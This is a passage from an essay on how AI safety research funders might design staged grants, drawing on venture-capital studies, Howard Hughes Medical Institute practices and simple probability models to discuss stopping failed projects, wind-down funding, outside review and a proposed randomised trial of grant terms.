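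The model only partly fits safety grants. In the model, success ends the payments, which is one reason to delay. But a team on Hobbhahn's ladder gets a much larger grant if it succeeds, so it has a strong reason to finish good work quickly. It also has more reason than in the model to hide a failure, or to improve its score without improving safety.

### Whether funders stop

*Throwing good money after bad* (Guler, 2007) found that political and institutional pressures lead venture capitalists to avoid ending unsuccessful investments in young companies. They do this even though they are experienced, usually pay in stages, and make more money if they drop losing companies. As funding rounds went on, expected returns fell, and investors became less likely to end a company's funding for poor performance.

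The second finding would mean little without the first, because companies that survive several rounds should be better than average, and a sensible investor accepts weaker prospects as the remaining cost falls. But if returns are falling too, investors are probably continuing to fund some companies for bad reasons, such as the money already spent or reluctance to admit failure in front of colleagues. A companion study, *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), followed American companies founded between 1989 and 1993. Signs of progress, such as patents, helped predict further investment in the companies that eventually succeeded, but not in those that failed.

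Stopping grants often can also hurt a funder's reputation. In a blog post, *Sunk Costs*, the venture capitalist Fred Wilson says his firm tries to judge each new investment only by the return on the new money. Yet it has given another round to every company it backed at the earliest stage, including a few that were "marginal or outright bad". Wilson explains that an investor who continues with only one company in ten will become known for it, and may stop hearing about the best companies. A safety funder that sets strict conditions for continued funding could have the same trouble attracting good teams.

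Safety funders also lack the profit motive that should make venture capitalists stop funding weak companies, and they often know their grantees personally. A commenter on *When is AI safety research harmful* disputed the idea that research is easier to stop than to start, arguing that work can be very hard to stop once people earn their living from it, especially when outsiders can't judge it. We don't have a good count of how often safety funders end weak projects, so this worry is plausible but not established.

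### A second funder

Even if one funder stops, another may step in. Suppose intervention B from the earlier example fails its trial. Its team goes to a second funder, who runs an independent trial of the same quality, and this time B passes. A second funder who knows nothing about the failure will raise the probability that B's idea is right from 0.30 to 0.63, and fund it. One who knows about both trials will see that they cancel out:

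3/7 × 1/4 × 4 = 3/7

The probability is back at 0.30, so this funder should choose A, just as it would have without any trial.

With four such funders who share no information, a project based on a wrong idea has a 59 percent chance of passing at least one trial. A project based on a right idea is almost certain to pass one, so having several funders protects good work from one funder's mistake. Bergemann and Hege also cite an argument that having several investors can make bad projects easier to end.

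Funders can only use each other's results if they know about them, and little of this information is public. Manifund notes that one funder hasn't posted a payout report in a long time, and that another hasn't said how much of the $30 million it raised has been spent. When AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, was short of money, commenters on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* had to guess why funders had turned it down. Failed research is also hard to trace. Braun planned to list ambitious projects that had failed, but dropped the idea because he was uncomfortable choosing whose work to include without a more careful analysis.

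### Making failure cheaper to admit

When the Howard Hughes Medical Institute ends a scientist's appointment, it provides two more years of reduced funding so the scientist can look for other money without closing the laboratory. AI safety funders could afford a shorter version. The first grant on Hobbhahn's ladder includes $2 million a year for salaries and overhead, so six months of wind-down funding would cost about $1 million. If 70 percent of projects fail the first gate, this would add $0.7 million to expected spending of $25.4 million, or less than 3 percent.

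The benefit could be larger. In the earlier example, the risk of losing the grant kept good people away and cut the value of B's trial from 2.48 units to 1.28. If a wind-down period recovered half of that loss, the trial would be worth 1.88. Promising a wind-down period would then be worthwhile as long as it used less than about 5 percent of the budget. But the funder has to announce it before hiring starts for it to affect who applies.

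A wind-down period also means a team loses less by admitting failure, but a team that hides a failure might still pass the gate by mistake. The funder could also pay for a clear negative result. Manso's model gives some support for this, since the best contract in it can reward early failure, but nobody seems to have tested the idea on research grants. The danger is that people will propose hopeless projects to collect the payment. The funder could limit this by paying only when an outsider can reproduce the result and it would change someone's funding decision, and by keeping the payment well below what a success would bring.

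### Outside judges and shared records

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute judges its scientists with the help of a panel of eminent researchers who hold no appointment there. An outside panel hasn't spent the money and doesn't have to defend the original choice. An AI safety funder could ask outsiders to recommend whether to continue a grant, and publish its reasons whenever it overrules them.

This works best when the gate is a test that an independent evaluator can run, and is much harder for theoretical work. One reply to Braun estimated that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate ambitious proposals, and that many of them have strong opinions and favourite directions. An outside panel drawn from such a small group may be swayed by rivalries instead of the friendships that swayed the funder's staff.

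A shared record would help with the second-funder problem. It could list the test, score, decision and reason for each project that reaches a gate. The score is the most important part, because if the record showed only that a funder had stopped paying, others might treat this as a final judgement, and one false stop would end a good project everywhere. With the score and a description of the test, a second funder can judge how much weight to give the failure.

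### Ending a project without dropping the person

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He got the grant anyway and spent nearly all his effort on the third project. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the reviewers who renewed the grant in 1984 wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The project led to a Nobel Prize in 2007.

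The story is memorable because he was right, and other scientists must have ignored good advice and wasted their grants. But his case still shows why a funder might judge the person separately from the project. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute says it funds "people, not projects", so a scientist can abandon a failing idea without losing their salary, and has less reason to defend it.

Hobbhahn's first grant splits easily in this way. The funder could guarantee the $2 million a year for salaries and overhead for three years, and make further computing money depend on the gate. If the project fails after a year, the guarantee costs another $4 million, but the team can spend the remaining two years on a better idea. The new idea may not go as well, since researchers who change direction face what FQxI's *Risky Business* calls a "pivot penalty". The guarantee also shouldn't last forever, because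 a team that has failed at several projects, or concealed a failure, has given the funder evidence about the team itself.

### How firm the gates should be

The answer depends on whether safety researchers respond to a strict gate mainly by playing safe or by working harder and reporting honestly. Myers and Tham considered a field experiment on grant terms too expensive, because the median grant at the universities they studied was $300,000 over three years. But safety funders are already making the grants, so they would only need to randomise the terms. Half the teams could face a firm gate after one year, while the other half got two guaranteed years at the same annual rate. An outsider who didn't know each team's terms could then judge whether the team had chosen a new direction.

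If 20 percent of teams with a gate and 50 percent of those without one chose new directions, about 31 teams in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The two groups together would be roughly the size of the Alignment Project's first round. If the shares were 20 and 35 percent instead, detecting the difference would take about 109 teams in each group, so several funders would have to pool their grants.

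The same experiment could measure hidden failures if the funder asked every team to log its experiments and an auditor compared each log with the final report. If teams with a gate leave out many more failures than teams without one, the funder should offer a wind-down period or move the gate later before making it any stricter. If they report just as honestly and choose equally bold projects, the funder has little reason to avoid a firm gate. The funder would see within months which projects teams chose, but learning whether the bolder ones did more good could take years.
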